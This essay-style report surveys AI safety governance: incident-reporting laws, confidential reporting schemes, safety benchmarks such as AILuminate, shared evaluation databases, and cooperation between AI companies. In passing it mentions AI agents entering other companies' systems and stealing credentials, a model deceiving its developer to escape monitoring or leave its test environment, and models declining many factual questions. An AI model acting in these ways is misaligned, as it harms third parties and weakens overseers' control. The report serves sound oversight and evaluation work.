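|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a death or injury after loss of control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
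| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the most capable models | 72 hours |

The Californian definition would probably have missed most of the cases above. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Stealing a security company's credentials, for example, harms nobody physically. The Californian law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a similar threshold for severe harm. The European code comes closer because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is less clear whether it applies to a test of an unreleased model.

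California exempts the reports from public-records requests and is to publish anonymised yearly summaries. It can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. If a concealed incident had a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, the maximum fine would cost $100,000 on average, which is little to a company with billions in revenue. Discovery may be unlikely when even the victims have noticed nothing.

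Employees can raise that chance. California's law prohibits retaliation against staff who work on critical safety risks and report a catastrophic danger, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites staff to report AI safety concerns and lists retaliation as misconduct. Such internal channels are useful, but the company that receives the report also has the most to lose from it, whereas NASA's system lets pilots report to someone other than their employer.

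### What an AI developer risks by reporting

Pilots who report incidents mainly fear losing their licences, and the FAA can remove that fear because it issues the licences. AI developers fear lawsuits, lost customers, stricter laws and giving useful details to competitors or attackers, and no single agency can protect them from all of these.

Even a perfect copy of ASRS would exclude many of the 2026 cases, because an agent entering another company's systems is more like an accident than a near miss, and NASA does not keep accident reports confidential. ASRS-style reporting would better suit cases where a model tries and fails to leave its test environment, or where a monitor stops an agent in time. No outsider has been harmed in these cases, so confidentiality would not deprive a victim of anything, and other developers could learn from the attempt.

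Removing names is also harder in AI. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a few technical details may be enough to identify one. The recipient would need technical expertise, legal protection against demands for its files, and no power to punish. A government testing institute or a non-profit such as METR could receive the reports. But an institute might have to share information with other agencies, and a non-profit that depends on developers for access may hesitate to offend them.

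The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members exchange some safety information confidentially. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends mandatory reporting only for precisely defined incidents and voluntary reporting for near misses, on the grounds that companies that fear penalties will share less. Aviation makes a similar division, but pilots do not decide what counts as an accident. In the wiki case, by contrast, OpenAI decided for itself that disclosure was not needed.

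Secrecy also has drawbacks. Anthropic searched its transcripts because of OpenAI's public disclosure. Similarly, TWA's pilots might have avoided the mountain if United's warning had reached them. A confidential alert to every developer could also have prompted Anthropic's search, but it would not have reached the maintainers of software libraries or the companies whose systems agents might enter. Outside researchers would also have had no transcript to check Anthropic's explanation against.

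Better reporting will not help much if nobody acts on the reports, as the Washington collision showed. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They call for stronger incentives and accountability, along with more reporting.

### Protection for outside researchers

People outside a company find many of its models' flaws, but testing a model for dangerous behaviour can break the company's terms of service. The company may then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to do this to researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. To keep developers from favouring friendly researchers, they suggested that universities or non-profits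 could help decide who gets access, and that people who lose accounts should be able to appeal. GISAID's users have asked for something similar.

Many developers already have programmes that reward people for reporting security bugs. One developer says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it permits testing by good-faith researchers through such a programme. But conventional security programmes may not cover a model that gives dangerous medical advice or treats one group of people worse than another.

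*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre and colleagues, proposes standard reports for flaws of all kinds, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects. The shared system matters because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed.

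A developer can promise not to sue researchers, but it cannot give up the claims of a prosecutor or another company. Researchers also need a date after which they may publish, or a developer could keep a flaw secret indefinitely. In 2023 a team that had made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. This delay works when the developer controls the only copy of the model and can change it. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer cannot repair their copies, and the flaw may remain after the 90 days.

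## AI safety benchmarks and shared evaluation results

A safety benchmark tests an AI system for dangerous behaviour before that behaviour causes an incident. It consists of a fixed set of test inputs and a rule for scoring the system's responses. For a chatbot, the inputs are prompts, such as a request for help making a bomb.

Benchmark developers first list the harms they want to test for and define what counts as an unacceptable response for each. They then write prompts that might produce such responses, run the prompts on an AI model and judge its responses, often with the help of another model. The score is usually the percentage of responses they judge unsafe.

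Making a benchmark takes skilled people, who may disagree. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One, who had worked on mental health, needed several rounds of annotation and long group discussions because even clinical psychiatrists disagreed about what was harmful. Another thought a benchmark should record such disagreement instead of removing it, since what counts as a stereotype varies around the world.

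### How a test wears out

AI models train on text from the web, where most published benchmarks can be found. Once a model has trained on a benchmark's prompts, a problem researchers call contamination, its score no longer shows how it would respond to new ones.

Suppose a model responds unsafely to 5 per cent of dangerous prompts. On a new test of 1,000 prompts, it would give about 50 unsafe responses. If it has learned safe responses to 400 of the prompts, it will fail on only about 30 of the other 600. Its score will improve from 5 to 3 per cent, but it will be just as likely to respond unsafely to a prompt it has never seen.

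Contamination resembles overgrazing on Hardin's pasture. A company that trains on the test, deliberately or not, gets a better score, while everyone who relies on the test loses information. In the earlier example of five laboratories, letting in another user took nothing from the members, but that holds only if the new laboratory runs the test without training on it. The prompts are non-rival, yet training on them uses up their value as a test. One of the developers told Li and colleagues that a prompt is valid only until someone shares it, and that he estimates an expiry date for every dataset he publishes.

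A test can also lose its value through saturation, when all the leading models score near the top. If one model fails on 2 prompts in 1,000 and another on 4, chance could easily explain the difference. Three of the five developers described saturation as a common reason for abandoning benchmarks. Saturation can be a sign of success, since the models may really have become safer in the ways the test measures.

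Safety benchmarks also become outdated as hate speech takes new forms and people find new ways around safeguards. One developer mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, which an older test of medical misinformation would miss. Keeping prompts secret reduces contamination, but hidden tests still need new prompts from time to time.

### Who makes AILuminate

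The AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots on how often they give hazardous responses. MLCommons, a non-profit that grew out of a project for measuring the speed of AI systems, develops it with the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singaporean government agency. Anyone could join the working group that designed the test, and its members chose the hazards by consensus (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists participants from more than 80 organisations, including universities, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

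The group settled on twelve hazards:

- Five can cause physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons such as nerve gas.
- Five usually cause other kinds of harm: non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property.
- Two depend on the setting: sexual content and specialised advice.

Some of the definitions are narrow. A chatbot can give medical, legal, financial or electoral advice if it adds a disclaimer, and the people who label responses ignore whether the advice is correct. A wrong dose with a warning to consult a doctor would therefore pass. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that the standard follows American cultural norms despite being meant for worldwide use, and that it had no public comment period.

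MLCommons hired three companies to write the prompts for its AILuminate benchmark. The first release had 24,000 prompts in English, divided equally among the hazards. Some represent a naive user who asks for something dangerous, and others a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The test does not include experts who adapt their attacks to a particular model. In an exploratory study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of prompts from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds of adaptation. A good AILuminate grade is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can resist a determined attacker.

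Sponsors help pay for the work, and MLCommons asks for more funding. Sponsors could also choose to have their systems included in the first public results. Several companies thus helped design a test of their own products. In response to this concern, MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* cites the open process and the outside prompt-writers, and says that there is "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. That is not very reassuring, since a company may care less about the long term than about a grade that helps it sell this year's chatbot. Keeping the official prompts secret is a better safeguard.

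### From responses to grades

An ensemble of AI models classifies each response as violating the standard or not. To train these models, MLCommons had three people label each sample response and used the majority label. A system's score is the percentage of its responses that the ensemble classifies as violations.

Most grades depend on how this score compares with a reference system's score. To set the reference score, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that are relatively open and have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores. The last column below assumes a reference score of 2 per cent for illustration.

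| Grade | Rule | Violations if the reference score is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of responses | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference score | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to less than 3 times the reference score | 3% to less than 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score | 6% or more |

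This method delays saturation, because a chatbot has to improve along with the reference models to keep its grade. The drawback is that "Good" does not mean a fixed level of safety.

The top grade is the exception because it allows at most 12 violations in 12,000 responses, however other systems perform. MLCommons tuned the ensemble to miss as few violations as possible, so it often classes safe responses as unsafe. If it did this to 0.2 per cent of safe responses, a flawless chatbot would appear to have 24 violations and miss the top grade. This bias affects the other grades less because the reference models face it too. Even so, Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error can span several grades.

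### What hiding the test gains and costs

MLCommons randomly divided the English prompts into a practice set for developers and a secret official set, with 12,000 prompts in each. Because the split was random, a chatbot should score about the same on both. If it does much better on the practice set, its developer has probably trained on those prompts. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can move into the official test.

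It is unclear how much of the practice set is public. Ghosh and colleagues say that 10 per cent is, with the rest available on request, while MLCommons's website describes all 12,000 prompts as public. There are four versions of the test:

| Version | Prompts | Who judges the responses | Use of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | A tenth of the practice set | An open model | Internal only |
| Offline practice | The full practice set | An open model | Internal only |
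| Online practice | About half of the full prompt set | MLCommons's private ensemble | Internal only |
| Official | The full hidden set | MLCommons's private ensemble | MLCommons publishes the grades |

A developer can ask MLCommons for an official test. MLCommons also chooses systems to test without a request, and when it announced its benchmarking policy, it promised the developers of those systems a practice test and advance notice.

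MLCommons cannot keep its test prompts completely secret, because it has to send them to a company's own servers to test a chatbot that runs there. It asks companies not to record the prompts but depends largely on their cooperation. Its rules also forbid developers from making a chatbot refuse questions on the test's topics just to improve its score, or advertising a grade for a system that differs from the one tested. Penalties include a public correction, limits on using the AILuminate name and a permanent ban, even for an accidental breach. Banning a major developer would make the comparison less useful to buyers, much as expelling a large vendor would hurt the CVE Program.

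Outsiders cannot check the grades because MLCommons keeps both the prompts and the ensemble secret. It has a good reason to hide the ensemble, since a developer with a copy could use it to filter out exactly the responses that would count as violations. But Ghosh and colleagues consider the ensemble's mistakes the largest source of error they have seen, and nobody outside can measure them. A developer with a poor grade cannot see which prompts its chatbot failed on and can only ask MLCommons to investigate.

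Researchers cannot publish their own results from the practice prompts. According to MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, publishing anything but official results is "strictly prohibited". The rule stops companies from advertising flattering practice scores, but it also prevents critics from showing that a chatbot does worse than its official grade suggests.

If MLCommons published old prompts when it replaced them, along with the responses and the ensemble's judgments, outsiders could check past grades without damaging the current test. MLCommons owns the prompts and has kept the right to release them, although it would have to pay for replacements. Alternatively, a public agency could hold the secret data. NIST has announced a programme that will use sequestered data to test models that developers volunteer.

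MLCommons' AILuminate benchmarks had been used to test 109 models by May 2026. In June, MLCommons still listed the safety test as version 1.0, though its FAQ describes a version 1.1 in English and French. The website lists Chinese as both available and in development. A newer test measures how much less safe a chatbot becomes when users try to trick it into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking). MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of this test in early 2026, but its website still listed draft version 0.5 in June. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned an Excellent safety grade and three earned Very Good. Because MLCommons removed the systems' names, buyers cannot use these results to choose a chatbot.

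### Every Eval Ever: pooling results instead of prompts

Laboratories can also share test results. This saves others the expense of running a large benchmark on many models, and it lets researchers see whether different people get the same score. Until recently, results were scattered across papers, company blogs and websites in incompatible formats.

In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, launched a shared format and database called Every Eval Ever. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe what each record can contain:

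- the source of the result, including whether the model's developer or someone else ran the test;
- the model, and the service or software through which the tester used it;
- the settings, such as the maximum length of a response and the "temperature", which controls how random responses are;
- the score and how to read it, since a high number is good on a coding test but bad on a test of toxic language;
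- optionally, a separate file with every prompt, response and individual score.

Contributors do not have to fill in these records by hand, because converters translate the output of three widely used testing programs, including the UK government's Inspect. Software then checks that each record has the required fields and the right kinds of data, and warns of duplicates, but it cannot check whether the score is correct. If two records conflict, the database keeps both. Contributors fix mistakes by adding a correction or retraction rather than changing the original. Core maintainers have the final say in disputes.

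By 4 May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Their paper also shows how results with the same name can differ, starting with an example from an earlier Hugging Face investigation.

| Test | Difference | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.7 in one report, 48.8 in another | Different testing software |
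| Llama 2 7B on WikiText, a test of predicting text | 5.47 with one program, 8.79 with another | Different units of text |
| Pythia on a reasoning test | Zero in the official results, low but above zero in a rerun | The official responses were empty |
| Three models on WikiFact, a test of facts | About 92% of individual scores matched | Probably randomness in the responses |
| Three models on matching product listings | No comparison possible | A change in row order selected different examples |

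The WikiText scores measure perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity equals *e*^(*L*/*N*), where *L* is the model's total prediction error and *N* is the length of the text. One program counted the length in words and the other in tokens, the pieces of words that models process. The total error was the same, so the scores differ only because the text has about 1.28 tokens per word. A researcher who took the scores from two different papers might conclude that one version of the model was much worse.

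The same mistakes could be more dangerous in a safety test than in any of these. Pythia scored zero for reasoning because its responses were empty. On a safety test, an empty response breaks no rule, so the same fault could produce a perfect score.

Checking the files of individual responses is the best way to find such errors, but those files contain the prompts. If MLCommons put complete records of its official test in an open database, it would reveal the prompts it is trying to keep secret. Pooling full results is therefore easiest for tests that are already public, which are also the most exposed to contamination.

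### What the pooled results leave out

Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records, so it includes many older results, but often without the settings needed to compare them. Many coalition members also worked on Evaluation Cards, a website that combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models and shows what is missing. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues used the website to examine about 102,000 results.

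They found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For most tests they checked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum response length. For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers gave none of these settings, while the outsiders gave 16.6 per cent of them on average.

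Of the pairs of models and benchmarks, 98.2 per cent had a result from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of them. Reuel and colleagues do not allow for chance variation, which may explain some of these differences. The cases are also unlikely to be typical, because organisations tend to test the most popular models and benchmarks. Still, the finding is a good reason not to rely on a single reported score.

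Safety benchmarks did better in one respect, with only 0.8 per cent of their results coming from developers alone, compared with 15.1 per cent for tests of AI agents. These figures cover only public results, not the private tests that companies run on their own models and sometimes on each other's.

### Inspect and the upkeep of contributed tests

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect as open-source software in 2024. A test in Inspect has a set of inputs, a "solver" that specifies how the model should work on them, and a "scorer" that marks the result. The solver can let a model use tools or take many steps, so Inspect can test agents as well as chatbots. Other laboratories can run the same test on different models without rewriting it, and Inspect keeps a detailed log of each run.

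A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains tests that outside contributors have adapted for Inspect. The institute created it with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute in Canada. Alexandra Abbas, Celia Waggoner and Justin Olive described eight months of maintaining more than 70 of these tests in *Developing and maintaining an open-source repository of AI evaluations* (2025). They organised contributors into cohorts, set up quality checks and developed statistical methods for deciding how often to repeat a test. In their view, maintaining the tests takes more specialised work than maintaining ordinary software.

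The product-matching example shows why. An ordinary program usually stops or behaves oddly when an update breaks it, but that test still ran and produced a plausible score on different examples. To notice such a change, a maintainer has to pay to run models again and compare the new results with the old ones. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presents joint work by the institute and the coalition on this problem.

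### Do developers keep their benchmarks up to date?

Most safety benchmarks do not belong to a maintained collection. Researchers publish a paper and a dataset, then often move on to other work. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They mainly studied design, but their results suggest that many of the benchmarks will need regular updates. About 81 per cent tested only for known risks, mostly with fixed prompts, so they will miss new kinds of harm unless someone adds prompts. Only 34 per cent stated which risks they did not cover.

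The scores can also be misleading. In 79 per cent of the benchmarks, the main measure was a simple proportion of passes or failures, which does not show how serious the failures are or how often people make such requests. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how common the request is in real conversations. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model:

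| Type of request | Requests the model refused | Share of real conversations | Estimated unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | About 1 in 90,000 conversations |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | About 1 in 110 conversations |

The last column follows from their formula, although they report a lower figure for sexual content. The two refusal rates look fairly similar, but the estimates differ by a factor of about 800. One bad response about suicide can do far more damage than one about sexual content, so the higher estimate for sexual content does not make it the bigger danger. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels. The share of each type of request changes over time, so estimates like these need updating too.

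Li and colleagues asked five developers about upkeep. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. One of them had intended to, but lost the incentive because he did not know whether anyone was using his benchmark. Another found it hard to get new data. Maintainers of open-source software also lack time and money, but they at least receive bug reports from users.

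The developers in industry assessed their own companies' products with internal evaluations instead of relying on published benchmarks. These evaluations drew on deliberate attacks by testers, records of real conversations and users' complaints. Companies can change them as soon as a new problem appears, and the results affect decisions about a product. However, companies rarely publish these evaluations, so outsiders cannot check or learn from them.

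Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Even in a random sample, four out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent, and this sample was not random because Li and colleagues found the developers through professional contacts and social media. The developers were also describing their own work and may have wanted to appear competent. The interviews do show how a benchmark could plausibly fall into neglect when its developer hears nothing from users, sees no reason to update it and moves on.

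Li and colleagues propose that a body such as NIST collect information on which benchmarks people use, and that universities and companies agree on when to revise or retire one. Evaluation Cards already has a field where developers can mark a benchmark as active, deprecated or replaced by a newer version. Reuel and colleagues checked 635 benchmarks and found the field empty for all of them.

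## Sharing safety knowledge between rival AI companies and states

AI companies learn some things about dangerous models that they cannot put in a public benchmark. A reliable way around a chatbot's safeguards, for example, would help attackers as well as the people trying to stop them. A company can still warn other developers privately, but they are its competitors.

The main channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit named after "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. By March 2025 all six had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks.

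### What the Forum's members share

The announcement, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as ways to bypass its safeguards or corrupt its training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be and what technical traces they leave.
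- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive the information. A May 2026 brief from the Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as improving safeguards and designing tests. A member that hears about a rival's new capability may write a test for it but may not use the report to build a better product. That rule is hard to enforce because an engineer who has read the report will still remember it when she returns to other work.

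The main constraint is the time of people who can judge what is safe to share. Members' experts and lawyers spent about a year settling the scope of the agreement and its legal protections.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that sharing information, ranging from security flaws to collections of jailbreaks, had helped members improve their models. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts about biology and computer security that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose.

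Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the update does not say how many warnings members exchanged, whether all six contributed or how quickly anyone acted. Sharing is voluntary, so a company could withhold its most important findings without breaking the agreement. The Forum has also published no penalties for misusing what others share. It has good reason to keep the warnings secret, but it could publish yearly totals without helping attackers. NASA publishes such totals for aviation reports, which are also confidential at first.

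The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, whose models may have the same flaws. However, each new recipient is another possible source of a leak. If each recipient independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a given secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with five recipients and about 45 per cent with thirty. An open database avoids this problem because its contents are already public.

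### Sharing, reporting and response

The May brief separates three activities that people often confuse:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a defined event, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who is involved | Companies, researchers and governments inform each other | Usually a company informs an authority | The company's own teams, with outside help if needed |
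| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |

If an AI agent escapes from a test, for example, response means stopping it and securing the systems it entered. Reporting means telling a regulator what happened, and sharing means telling other developers which weakness to look for in their own tests.

The Forum warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a duty to report to the government. That is plausible, but a company should not be able to satisfy its duty to the public by telling only its competitors. The law can avoid both problems by basing the duty to report on the event itself. A company would then have to report a serious incident whether or not it had told its rivals, and could discuss a harmless near miss with them without having to report it.

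### Copying models through their outputs

In 2026 companies also used the Forum against the commercial threat of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually to get similar abilities at much lower cost. Developers often distill their own models, but most forbid customers from using distillation to build a competing product.

In April, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* carried a Bloomberg report that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect forbidden distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. OpenAI had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*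 that by September the companies had taken the matter to the US authorities, and China had threatened "countermeasures" against attempts to constrain its models.

The companies argue that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, which would make distillation a safety problem. Distillation also takes customers from them. Cooperation is probably easier as a result, since every member gains from stopping the copying and the burden falls on outsiders. But a member that reports a dangerous flaw in its own model may harm itself. Success against distillation is therefore weak evidence that members share information that embarrasses them.

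### Trade secrets, liability and attackers

*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to coordinated slowdowns by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists several legal risks of cooperation, including liability, export controls and the loss of trade secrets. A detailed test report can reveal how a company trained its model. In a lawsuit, it can also become evidence that the company knew about a flaw and failed to fix it.

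To protect trade secrets, companies can describe how a model behaved without giving details of its training. To limit liability, a law could stop plaintiffs from using a shared warning as evidence, much as the FAA cannot use a pilot's report to NASA. The protection should cover the warning but not the underlying facts, or victims would lose evidence they could otherwise have obtained. Some findings could also help attackers, which is a reason to share them only with the people who can fix the problem.

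### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. When competitors agree to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without examining its benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing and sharing incident reports would probably survive the rule of reason, but that uncertainty may still deter companies. Agreements to pause development carry more risk because they limit output. He examines four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

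| How the pause works | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause if one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities | High |
| Companies sign separately with the same auditor, and all pause if one model fails | Uncertain; objective tests by an independent auditor would help their defence |
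| The law requires the pause | None, if companies only do what the law requires |

Felstead discusses several remedies:

- Congress could extend a 1993 law on joint research. It guarantees the rule of reason for research under a contract, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The law excludes restrictions on output, so he suggests an exception for temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.
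- Congress could exempt exchanges of information about frontier risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such a bill.
- The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew the previous ones in December 2024.
- Companies could describe a specific plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would object.

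The old guidelines would not have helped much anyway. They presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three independent efforts could substitute for it. If most of the leading AI companies worked together, too few would remain outside to meet that threshold.

### The dispute over an exemption

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued all four companies. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

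The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement, and public support for an essay may not be enough. But the suit illustrates a weakness of official guidance that Felstead had pointed out, which is that a regulator's promise not to sue doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

Officials doubted that companies needed an exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who was leading the Justice Department's competition division, offered to meet any laboratory with concerns. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also thought a waiver was unnecessary and said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της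 AI* (2026).

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned of a more basic problem, that courts applying the rule of reason may not be allowed to count safety in an agreement's favour. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe engineering.

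If courts applied that reasoning to AI, judging pauses under the rule of reason would not be enough to protect them. Congress would have to either require a pause or state that safety can justify one. Warnings about specific flaws are much easier to defend because they do not limit what anyone sells. Guidance like the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity would probably be enough to protect them.

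An exemption could also hurt smaller developers. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, warned that the leading laboratories could use safety rules to preserve their lead. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company helping to decide which test results are acceptable can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Any exemption should therefore cover warnings about dangers but not joint decisions about who may release a model.

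Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a body that would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They based the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA works under a federal regulator, and firms that deal with the public generally have to join. Neither would be true of the proposed authority, and its enforcement powers remain unclear.

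### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could study the models themselves.

They published their findings that August. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, while o3 did well on most of its tests. The tests put the models in artificial situations, and each company knew its own models better than its rival's, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the companies.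 They are more useful for finding problems that a developer's own tests had missed.

The exercise could not prevent an unsafe release, because the models were already on sale. A binding agreement that the two companies discussed in 2026 would have had the same limitation. It would have given each company access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Both would have promised not to keep data from the tests. In September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that the companies had not completed the agreement.

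Access to unreleased models would make the tests more useful, but it would also show a competitor what a company was about to sell. An outside evaluator can examine such a model without giving a rival that advantage.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic provided six people from the non-profit METR with office space, company computers and nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish information that would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets.

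UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with different rights to publish:

- At the highest level, METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of a model's architecture.
- Evaluators at the middle level receive less information than METR but can also publish without approval.
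- At the lowest level, evaluators such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

METR can publicly object to a redaction, but it cannot reveal what Anthropic removed. The possibility of a public objection gives Anthropic a reason not to remove too much. It is a weaker safeguard than an independent ruling on disputed passages, because readers cannot judge whether an objection is justified.

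In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Any delay should have a fixed end, as with delays in disclosing flaws that outside researchers find.

Evaluators who work with several companies can compare those companies' safety practices, but they cannot freely share what they learn. Anthropic limits access to details of its architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of the team embedded there. Other developers therefore benefit mainly from what METR publishes.

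Six people also cannot read everything a large AI company produces, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He called the arrangement a pilot. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. But METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, while a bank cannot send its examiners away.

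### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes can test models without competing to sell them. In November 2024 institutes from nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

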